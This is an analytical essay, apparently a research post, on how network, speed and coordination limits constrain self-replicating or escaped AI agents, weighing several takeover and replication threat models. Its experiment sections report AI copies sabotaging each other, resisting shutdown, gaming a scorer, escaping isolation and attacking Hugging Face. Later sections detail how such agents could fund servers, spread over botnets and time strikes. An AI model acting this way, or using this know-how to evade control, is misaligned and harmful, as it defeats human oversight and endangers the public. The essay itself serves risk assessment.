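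Slow models make timeouts less useful. If a copy needs 15 minutes to write a reply, the others learn very little from 10 minutes of silence. Ordinary software on the same machine can send a signal every second, but the signal shows only that the machine is on, not that the model is making progress.

### When the network is cut

In a talk in 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, defined these terms precisely and proved the conjecture:

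- **Consistency:** the service behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time, so anyone who reads a value after a change gets the new value.
- **Availability:** every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages between machines.

Suppose copies in Europe and America share a record that shows a budget of $10,000, and a fault cuts the connection between them. The European copies spend $8,000 and update their record. An American copy then checks how much is left. Its machine can return $10,000, which is wrong, or wait for the connection to return, which makes the record unavailable until then. Clocks don't solve this, because the American machine has the same information whether or not the European copies have spent the money.

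Majority systems give up availability when the network splits. Suppose three of the five copies that keep the record are in Europe and two are in America. If the link between them fails, the European copies can still approve payments, but the American copies can't until the link is restored. If the network breaks into groups of two, two and one, no group has the three copies needed to approve a payment.

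Gilbert and Lynch also describe a compromise that keeps the service available. A machine requests the latest value from a central one and, if no reply arrives within a fixed time, uses the last value it received. Once messages have been getting through for long enough, every machine catches up. This works for a web page that can be slightly out of date, but if two groups of machines have both spent the same money, catching up does not undo the spending.

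Isolating part of a network can hamper an agent without removing any of its copies. If the agent's design requires the copies to agree, they may have to stop making joint decisions. Otherwise, they may start to work against each other.

### Impostors and corrupted copies

A defender might take over a copy, or add an impostor, and make it tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine a group of generals that includes m traitors. They prove that with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if the group has at least 3m + 1 members.

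Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat. Either the commander or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can compare what they heard and follow the majority.

A group of five can therefore tolerate two crashed members but only one liar, and a group of 100 can tolerate 33 liars. If defenders added 50 impostors to 100 genuine copies, the group would have 150 members, one fewer than it needs to tolerate 50 liars.

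Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem much easier. Lieutenants can expose a commander who signs two conflicting orders by comparing them, so the loyal members can agree no matter how many traitors there are. But a defender who seizes a copy may get its signing key and could then send false messages in its name. The method also needs synchronised clocks and a limit on how long messages take, so that members can tell when a message is missing.

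Both methods assume that the members know who belongs to the group. An agent that runs an open-weight model can't use the weights as proof of membership, because anyone can download them. It needs another way to recognise its own copies, such as secret keys that every new copy has to receive.

The original methods also need up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) messages for n members and m traitors. That is 6 for four members and one traitor, but 3.6 million for 16 members and five traitors. Lamport and colleagues note that combining messages would reduce the number, and later methods need far fewer. Delay is less of a problem, because coping with five traitors takes six rounds of messages, or 0.3 seconds if each message takes 50 milliseconds.

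Voting can't correct a mistake that most members share. Lamport and colleagues recommend giving important systems several separate sources of input, such as several radars for missile defence. Copies of one model may also share a weakness, so if they all read the same misleading web page, most may draw the same wrong conclusion and a vote would only confirm it.

### Voting is quick, but reading and writing are slow

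A leader can send a proposal through 10,000 kilometres of fibre and get the votes back in a tenth of a second. Real connections are slower, but a vote across continents should still take well under a second.

Writing the proposal takes much longer. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token message takes 6 seconds. At 0.39 tokens a second, the speed of Zhou and Freeman's television boxes, it takes 13 minutes. Moving all the copies into one building would save only a fraction of a second on the vote. (Distance matters more if each copy is itself a split model, because it then slows the writing too.)

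Reading becomes the main problem as the number of copies grows. If each of the 133,000 copies of Gemma on a botnet the size of Kimwolf wrote a 100-token report, the reports would total 13.3 million tokens, or about 60 megabytes of text. A 20-megabit-per-second connection could receive them in 24 seconds, but one copy would need 39 days to read them, assuming the boxes read ten times as fast as they write.

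An H200 running the one-byte Llama at about 3,000 tokens a second could process the reports in an hour and a quarter. It would have to process them in pieces, because the KV cache for the whole text would take up over 4 terabytes. If every copy in the population read every report, the copies would process 1.8 trillion tokens in total, more than Covenant-72B's entire pretraining run used.

A hierarchy greatly reduces the load. Suppose the copies form groups of 60, and each group's leader reads 6,000 tokens of reports and writes a 100-token summary. About 2,200 leaders pass their summaries to 37 higher leaders, who summarize them for a single copy at the top. On the television boxes, this takes about an hour and 20 minutes.

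The copy at the top reads only 3,700 tokens out of the original 13.3 million, so a warning that only one copy noticed could easily be left out of the summaries. The hierarchy also makes some copies more important than others. Removing one of the 37 higher leaders cuts off about 3,600 copies until another takes its place.

Voting on a fixed question is much faster than working out which options to vote on. Yes-or-no votes from all 133,000 copies fit in 17 kilobytes, and ordinary software can count them almost instantly.

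### What identical weights add

Unlike the two generals, a copy of a model can predict fairly well what another copy would do in a given situation by considering what it would do itself. If the copies also have the same instructions, they can follow the same rule without discussing it. Halpern and Moses point out that a group can have common knowledge because of what its members know before they join. For example, licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and all know that other drivers know it.

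The prediction isn't perfect, because software usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model chooses plan A 90% of the time and plan B 10% of the time. Two copies that choose separately will pick the same plan 82% of the time, but ten copies will all agree only 35% of the time, and 100 copies almost never will. Always taking the most probable token removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences can remain if the copies run on different chips or store the weights with different precision.

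A larger problem is that the copies see different things. Suppose they are all instructed to move to a backup server if the main one fails. One copy sees the main server fail, while another, in a different country, has not checked it. The second copy can predict exactly what the first would do if the server failed, but it doesn't know whether the server has failed. By Halpern and Moses's definition, a machine knows a fact only if the fact is true in every situation that the machine can't distinguish from the actual one. Identical weights don't help a copy distinguish situations that look the same from where it is.

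To predict another copy's next action reliably, a copy needs the text that the other has read, so the copies still have to send and read that text. They can avoid some of this work by watching something they can all see. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots that agree in advance to meet at one place if the sun is shining and at another if it isn't. Both robots can choose the same place by checking the weather, but neither can use the weather to report a discovery of its own.

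### Planning for copies that see different things

An agent could try to work out a complete plan before its copies separate, with an action for everything each copy might see. The copies would then need no further messages. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows that finding the best such plan is extremely hard in general, even for two agents with the same goal.

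The paper compares three versions of the problem. In each, an agent or group of agents takes a fixed number of steps in an uncertain world and tries to earn the highest total reward.

| Who acts | Complexity class | Time needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete | a power of the problem's size |
| One agent that sees only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | exponential, with known exact methods |
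| Two or more agents that each see a different part | NEXP-complete | most likely doubly exponential |

Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. This is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and 18 billion billion when n is 6.

The difficulty comes from the number of possible plans, which is large even in a small example. Suppose two copies each see one of two signals at every step and then choose one of two actions. Over five steps, a copy could see 62 different sequences of one to five signals. A plan needs an action for each sequence, so there are 2⁶² possible plans for one copy and about 2 × 10³⁷ possible pairs of plans.

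A single agent can plan from its current estimate of the situation, so it doesn't have to search through all its plans. Two copies that see different signals don't share an estimate. The best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on signals the first hasn't seen.

Bernstein and colleagues' result concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, and many real tasks are much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein explain that the problem splits into one simple problem per agent if each agent's actions and observations don't affect the others and the total reward is the sum of their separate rewards. Copies writing for separate customers are close to this case. For harder tasks, an agent can use a rough plan that works well enough, as companies and armies do. But Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that guaranteeing a plan close to the best is, in general, as hard as finding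 the best one, so the agent often couldn't tell how much better it might have done.

Communication can also improve the plan. Goldman and Zilberstein show that when agents can message each other directly, it is enough to share their observations without discussing their intentions. Five copies on fast servers could do this every few seconds if their observations were short. The 133,000 copies on television boxes would have to rely mostly on summaries and on instructions received before they separated.

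## How groups of model copies behave in practice

The proofs about agreement concern machines that share a goal and know who the other members are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tests what happens when neither condition holds.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Three copies of the same model each ran on a separate virtual machine. Each copy had its own target programming language and had to translate a program on a fourth machine into it. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the four-hour test 120 times with each model.

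With every model tested, the copies soon took each other's changes for deliberate interference and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and left programs running that kept shutting down the others' work. Some disguised their own software as another copy's.

The models differed mostly in how the fights ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force, with one copy locking the others out, or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. The truce figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one copy first won by force and only later restored the others' access.

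Anthropic reports no comparison group in which the copies knew about each other from the start, so it is unclear how many fights a simple warning would have prevented. In runs where the copies worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile, they left written apologies, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly". In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their original instructions. The copy working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

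Copies of an escaped agent would normally start with the same instructions, but copies with compatible goals can still shut each other down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes an accident in which copies solving mathematics problems sometimes started in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on how often they could call the model. Many of them shut down the copies they shared with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them. Anthropic found only one such case in its monitoring of internal use, so the accident is evidence that this can happen but provides little evidence of how often it would.

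### Ten thousand agents on one proof

A month after the conflict test, a far larger group worked together on one problem. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Their combined working time was 880,000 hours, or about a century. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second, the group wrote about 158 billion tokens, far more than any one copy could read.

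A program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to read it all, and one agent can build on another's result without trusting it or knowing how the other found it. A failed attempt wastes computing time but does not damage other agents' work. The three copies in the conflict test could not settle their disagreement this way, because no check could determine which programming language was right.

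Central hosting also lets a company give all its agents compatible tasks, keep their results in one place and run every copy on fast chips. Scattered copies could still use a proof checker, and proofs are small enough to send over slow links. Their main disadvantage would be lower speed. At 2 tokens a second, which is typical of a model split between distant machines, the same amount of writing would take three months.

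In a smaller project, described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 copies divided up the work of writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a chip. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system for three types of chip. This goal is also easy to check, since the compiler either builds Linux or fails.

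According to course slides from UT Austin, each copy claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared code repository before starting work. If two copies claimed the same task, the second claim caused a conflict and that copy had to try again. The copies didn't need to discuss who would do which task, but they all had to be able to reach the same repository. A copy that lost its connection could finish its current task but could not safely claim another.

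Anthropic's researchers also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, a goal that is much harder to check. All the games were bad. They didn't run at a playable speed, and their controls were baffling. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

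### Which tasks gain from more agents

In the most systematic comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in teams of up to four. In independent teams, the agents never communicated, and a final step only joined their answers together. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked the results. Other teams discussed the task as equals or combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Each team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so adding agents left fewer steps for each.

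The table shows how two kinds of team changed the success rate relative to one agent.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Independent team | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | no change |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

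Financial analysis benefits from multiple agents because it divides naturally. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations. Making an object in Minecraft, however, takes about three steps, each depending on the one before. Teams of agents split these steps into separate jobs, such as looking up a recipe and checking the inventory, then used up their budget telling each other things a single agent would have seen immediately.

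Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, adding agents changed performance by only −0.3%. Adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that picked the best type of team for 87% of the cases held back for testing. The model explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing how to organise a team than for predicting how well the team will do.

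Holding the total number of steps fixed suits an agent that pays for its tokens. An agent running on a botnet gets each extra device for free, so it would lose less by adding copies that contribute little. The models are also from 2025, and Anthropic's game experiment suggests that newer ones are getting better at working together, at least on shared code.

Searching for flaws in software is another task that divides well. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about 100,000 per flaw. Separate copies that each searched an assigned part of the code used about 310,000 tokens per flaw. But about half of the flaws the group found were in places where the separate copies had not looked. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable within the same parts of the code. The two methods found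 only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than either alone.

When agents depend on each other's work, the best group size is smaller. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents building applications together and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. Tokens per agent rose again in larger groups. The Navier–Stokes run shows that eight is not a general limit but applies to that way of working.

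### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Teams whose agents worked independently scored 17.2, teams of equals 7.8 and teams with a coordinator 4.4. A coordinator can catch a mistake before it enters the final answer, while an independent team has no step for comparing answers.

Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents. That is only 1.2 times as many, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that the teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the spread of errors was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance, and the wasted effort seems to have mattered more.

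For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues labelled more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems and identified 14 types of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). In one breakdown, given in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, about 42% of the failures came from system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from breakdowns between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or missing information, and the rest came from poor checking of the results. Better prompts alone did not fix these failures.

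Discussion can also create errors. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects from medicine to finance. Most of the failures were in how the groups corrected mistakes and reached a decision, and many appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some groups agreed too early or ignored a minority that was right. The study included only failures, so it can't show how often discussion goes wrong, but it suggests that adding rounds of messages is not a dependable remedy.

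### Coordination without messages

Copies of one model often make the same choice without discussing it. When 30 agents started Anthropic's game project at the same moment, 18 of them named their working version of the code "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name, even though the number of possible names was practically unlimited.

Identical choices can help the copies. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public price list.

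Identical choices cause problems when the copies need to do different things. Agents sharing a system of limited capacity all tried to submit their jobs first by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Ordinary network software avoids such jams by waiting a random time before retrying, and an agent's designer could add the same rule.

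### How copies come to differ

The copies in the conflict test had identical weights, so different instructions were enough to put them in conflict. Copies that start with the same instructions can still diverge because each reads different things. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that agents' understanding of their shared situation overlapped by only 34% after 10 interactions.

Groups of model copies can make worse decisions than a single copy with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four copies a choice between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better one were split among them, so each copy had to share the facts only it had. Groups of Mythos 5 copies voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, less often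 than chance. A single copy given all the facts got nearly every case right, so the facts were sufficient and the groups failed to combine them in discussion.

Copies lose information when they summarize each other's summaries. If each summary keeps 95% of the important details in an instruction, and each copy passes on only its own summary, about 60% of the details remain after ten steps. Sending the original instruction along with each summary avoids this and adds only a few kilobytes, but it can't restore observations that no copy wrote down.

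Written notes, such as the inherited ones that helped small models install software on new devices, can pass on mistakes as easily as useful lessons. Anthropic tested how well models detect a bad source by giving one copy reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could notice the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Altering an agent's shared notes could therefore mislead some models much more than others.

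Copies on different kinds of machines may also have different weights. A small graphics card might need a version of the model stored at half a byte per weight, while a server uses two bytes. Suppose the two versions choose the same action 99.9% of the time when they see the same text. They would match for 100 steps in a row 90% of the time, but for 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. After their first different action, they see different results and have less and less context in common. They can still share the same goals and pursue them in different ways. Fine-tuning is more serious because it can change what a copy tries to do. If only some copies receive the new weights, the group may end up with two sets of goals.

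### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of agents organising themselves happened in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a software store they all used. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

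*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the message board and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. About 95% of the agents ran the same unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for other ways to make the automatic scorer pass them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

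The group began with one agent's request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the message board. About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The successor directed projects involving hundreds of agents, but it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

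The agents developed rules for shared files, with one owner per file and the right to call a halt or veto a change. The rules sometimes worked well. When one owner went silent and its file disappeared, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied. A third ordered a hold, but somebody overwrote its work anyway.

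Impersonation also became a problem, at first by accident. Within days, some agents adopted the standard solution, which is to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Many agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail, to gather information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but gave in and concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

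### Did the group's goal drift?

The incident gives a rough measure of goal drift, in which an agent gradually shifts from its original goal to another. During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They had been told to solve a test problem using one particular weakness, and many recognised that the attack was outside those limits. In a few days, the group went from solving the problems to fooling the scorer, and then to breaking into another company.

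Their final aim changed much less. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group stayed focused on its modest goal of passing the test. Anderson still expects such groups to become more ambitious over time, because agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others. The argument is plausible, but this incident gives it little support. The incident also lasted less than a week and involved agents with similar tasks, so it is a poor guide to what a population with varied tasks would do over several months.

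The agents may follow one another partly because of their training. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to assist a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to others. An agent without this training might be harder to recruit. The behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models. In a separate AISI test, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between runs.

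The agents also shared a mistaken belief. Within hours, they had worked out the answers that the scorer would accept. They didn't submit them, because they had read a paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores on the first night. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

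The agents corrected other mistakes quickly. When one agent predicted when their machines would next restart, and the restart didn't happen, others soon rejected its theory. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test because each agent shut down after submitting its answer. Having 1,200 copies helped when events could prove a copy wrong, but it hardly helped when all the copies had read the same paper and got no feedback.

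The group depended heavily on a few members and on one meeting place. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended them. Activity then fell sharply. Losing an earlier message board had less effect. OpenAI had erased that board, without having detected it, when it replaced the software store on 6 July. New agents were leaving messages for each other again within a day of the experiments restarting.

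The investigators warn that their account may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They had six days to study an enormous amount of text and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse most of it. Its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view.

All these agents ran on OpenAI's machines, but their messages would have needed very little bandwidth. If the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files averaged 70 tokens each, they came to about 20 megabytes of text, which a 20-megabit-per-second connection could carry in 8 seconds. Reading would again be the slow part on weak devices. A copy of Gemma running on 15 television boxes would take 13 days to read the messages, more than twice as long as the agents took to write them.

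## Which threat models the limits weaken and which they leave intact

The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged little data, but they ran on fast chips that OpenAI paid for. Other threats have different requirements. The table compares nine of these threats by how fast a copy must think, how much data its machines must exchange, what the work costs, how long the agent must stay unnoticed and how closely its copies must agree.

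| Threat model | Speed of thought | Communication | Money | Time unnoticed | Agreement between copies | What the limits do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One capable model split over household devices | high if it must react to people | constant, for every token | little | days to weeks | none, as there is one copy | weaken it greatly |
| Slow population of small copies | low | little | almost none | a few days per copy | little | weaken it partly |
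| Full copies on rented or bought servers | moderate | little | about $500 a day per rented server | weeks per copy | little | slow its growth |
| Hosted-model agent | any | text only | the host's price per token | until the task is finished | little | leave short tasks intact |
| Persuasion or fraud | low | little | little | months, but losing some copies does no harm | little | leave it intact |
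| Simultaneous worldwide strike | low before the strike, high after it | little before, much after | depends on the targets | weeks or months | the exact time, then much more | weaken surprise, not timing |
| Secret self-improvement outside data centres | very high in total | heavy for pretraining | thousands to billions of dollars | months | all copies need the same new weights | weaken pretraining greatly, fine-tuning hardly |
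| Stolen weights run by a state or company | any | short cables | the thief pays | during the theft | depends on the use | leave it intact |
| Agent inside its developer's data centre | any | short cables | the developer pays | until it has acted | depends on the plan | leave it intact |

### One capable model split over household devices

Distance weakens this threat more than any other. Muse Spark Open generates 1.5 tokens a second for a single task when it runs on 21 home computers. If an agent running this way is fighting a defender for control of a network, and each needs 2,000 tokens of thought per move, the agent takes 22 minutes per move. A defender running the same model on one H100 server takes 32 seconds, so it makes about 42 moves for each of the agent's.

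A slow model can still plan. At 1.5 tokens a second, it writes about 130,000 tokens a day, or nearly 100,000 words, and can finish a 10,000-token answer in under two hours. The limits therefore rule out a distributed agent that outthinks people in real time, but not one that works on a single problem for weeks. Few agents would have a reason to work this way, though, because a rented server could write the same 130,000 tokens in 34 minutes for about $13.

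How much these limits weaken a threat model depends on how many machines one copy of the AI needs. If a copy ran on two home computers over the same slow links, network delay alone would limit it to 18 tokens a second, and if it ran on one, there would be no network delay. If models keep shrinking at the rate Puri measured, one as good as the 10-trillion-weight model, which now needs 250 gaming cards, would fit on two or three in about two years.

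### A slow population of small copies

It is a close call whether defenders could contain the household replicators that Zhou and Freeman expect. A copy of the 9-billion-weight model needs two television boxes, and I assume it stops working if it loses either one. I also assume the population doubles every 32 hours before losses, the fastest of the earlier estimates. One copy then becomes a million in about six weeks if owners clean their devices only at the rate Çetin and colleagues measured among people who received no notice, or in about 12 weeks if internet providers quarantine every infected household.

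If installation took twice as long, the population would shrink under quarantine, and without quarantine it would need nearly seven months to reach a million. The tipping point is a doubling time of 1.9 days with quarantine, or 3.6 days without.

Even a population running on all two million boxes of the Kimwolf botnet would have little computing power, but some harms depend more on the number of devices. Two million connections of 20 megabits a second could direct 40 terabits a second at websites. Ordinary botnets already flood websites with traffic, so a language model would mainly make such a botnet better at spreading to unfamiliar devices. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, similarly points out that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

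Faster devices would make this threat much more serious. A recent phone can run an 8-billion-weight model at 19 tokens a second, about 50 times the speed of the 15 television boxes. A million such phones could write as much text as 7,000 full H100 servers, though their owners would probably notice the heat and drained batteries. Phones are generally much harder to take over than off-brand television boxes, and this difference protects people more than slow networks do.

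### Full copies on rented or bought servers

A copy that fits on one server loses almost nothing by being far from the others. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte. A model that size fits on a server with eight H200s, leaves 128 gigabytes for the KV cache, and takes 17 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte a second.

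Obtaining the weights may be harder. Air and colleagues distinguish between a self-replicating agent that a person deliberately releases and one that escapes by itself. A leading closed model that escapes must first steal or recreate its own weights, and may then need specialised hardware. An agent that settles for an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights.

Money then limits how fast the population grows. Suppose each server earns 20% more than its $526 daily rent, and the agent has to pay a week's rent in advance for every new one. Each server then takes 35 days to earn enough for another. If rental companies close the average server sooner than that, the population shrinks, even though copying the model takes only minutes. Buying hardware avoids the risk of a rental company closing the server but slows growth further. The 21 second-hand cards and their computers cost $30,000,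 so a set that earned $40 a day more than its electricity cost would take two years to pay for another.

One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger threshold at a model that could keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to create "arbitrarily many replicas of itself". Replicating without limit is much harder than staying running. One server costs $192,000 a year to run, which a modest criminal business could pay. A serious criminal operation that took in one per cent of the FBI's figure for email fraud losses could support about 150 servers, far short of arbitrarily many.

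The limits therefore leave a small, persistent operation intact and make explosive growth unlikely. An agent that earned twice its rent would need seven days to save for each new server, so to stop it growing, rental companies would have to find the average copy within a week. If the agent could take over suitable servers without paying, its doubling time might fall to a few hours. It would soon run out of unguarded servers if there were few of them, but if there were many, explosive growth would no longer be unlikely.

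### An agent that uses a hosted model

Most of the physical limits disappear for an agent that uses a hosted model. An agent running 100 tasks at once, each at 50 tokens a second, writes 18 million tokens in an hour. That costs about $7 at the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, assuming each of that model's science answers takes 1,000 tokens. The agent's own machine can be a cheap laptop.

In exchange, the hosting company can stop every copy by refusing its requests. The protection this gives depends on how long the harmful task takes compared with how long the company needs to recognise the agent. With a two-month delay, like those in the incidents of 2026, refusing requests is no defence against an attack that takes an afternoon, but a fairly good one against a plan that takes a year.

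The agent is harder to stop if it can use models from several companies. If three companies offer good enough models and each independently has a 90% chance of identifying the agent within a week, there is a 73% chance that all three identify it. If any company misses it, the agent can continue there. Sharing information about suspicious accounts would raise the chance that all three identify the agent, because one company's discovery could help the others.

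A commenter in an online discussion of self-replicating agents expects most of these agents to switch to models they can copy and run themselves once such models are good enough, because that makes the agents much harder to shut down. This seems right for an agent meant to keep running for a long time, though an agent that needs the best available model for a few hours would still do better with a hosted one.

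### Persuasion, fraud and other slow work

Scattered copies of an agent are very well suited to writing to many separate people. A full H100 server can write about 780,000 messages of 300 tokens a day, for less than a tenth of a cent each. Fifteen television boxes take 13 minutes to write one message, but someone waiting for an email would not notice the delay. The copies don't need to agree on anything, and when defenders remove one, only its own conversations stop.

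Sending messages is easier than getting results from them. If a fraud earned $1,000 from one message in a million, a server would take in about $780 a day and cover its rent. At one message in two million, the server would lose money. Better spam filters could therefore make the fraud unprofitable even though the agent's computing is cheap.

Persuasion for political ends doesn't have to make money, and may be harder to notice. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, discusses the reaction to a study in which researchers secretly used AI to change people's opinions. The public debate was mostly about the researchers' conduct, and hardly anyone discussed the possibility that well-funded groups were already doing the same thing unnoticed. This is a good reason to think that such a campaign could stay hidden, but not evidence that it could cause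 a catastrophe. An agent would compete for attention with governments, companies and campaigners who can use the same models. To judge the danger, we would need to know how many people change their minds per thousand messages, and for how long.

Helping a person make a biological weapon is also slow work in this sense, because one copy of the model can answer the person's questions without speed or help from other copies. The danger depends on how much the model knows, whether it refuses and how skilled the person is. Limits on networks and hardware therefore offer no protection once a capable enough model fits on a machine the person can use.

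### A simultaneous worldwide strike

Scattered copies of an agent can attack many countries at once without messaging each other if they know their targets and the time in advance. Ordinary computers can set their clocks over the internet to within a fraction of a second, which is accurate enough to coordinate such an attack.

Such a plan goes out of date. Suppose each target has a 1% chance per day of changing in a way that spoils the prepared attack, for example when its owner installs an update. After 30 days, 26% of the attacks no longer work, and after 100 days, 63%. Each copy can repair its own part of the plan without telling the others, provided its model is capable enough. But if a copy learns that defenders know the date, it has to warn the others, which brings back the two generals' problem.

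The copies might instead try to guess what the others would do. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on this ability. In one set of tests, each player chose from a list of answers, none of them correct, and tried to match another player without communicating. The researchers scored the results by the chance that two randomly chosen players match:

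match rate = sum over options of m × (m − 1) ÷ (n × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of players and m is the number who chose a given option. If eight of ten copies choose Monday and two choose Tuesday, the match rate is 58 ÷ 90, or 64%. In a population of 1,000 copies, the same split would mean 200 copies attacking on the wrong day.

The models often did as well as people. Models from the same family matched each other considerably more often than mixed groups did, which favors an agent made of copies. But people clearly did better on questions whose obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning did not help, and sometimes made the results worse. One model wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Copies that see the same facts in a different order could fail to match for the same reason, so a plan would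 be more reliable than guessing.

A plan agreed in advance can replace communication in a single attack, but not in a sustained campaign. After the first hour, each copy of the agent sees different damage and responses, and the prepared instructions cover less and less of what is happening. An agent trying to take and keep power would need its copies to exchange information and change plans while governments were disconnecting networks.

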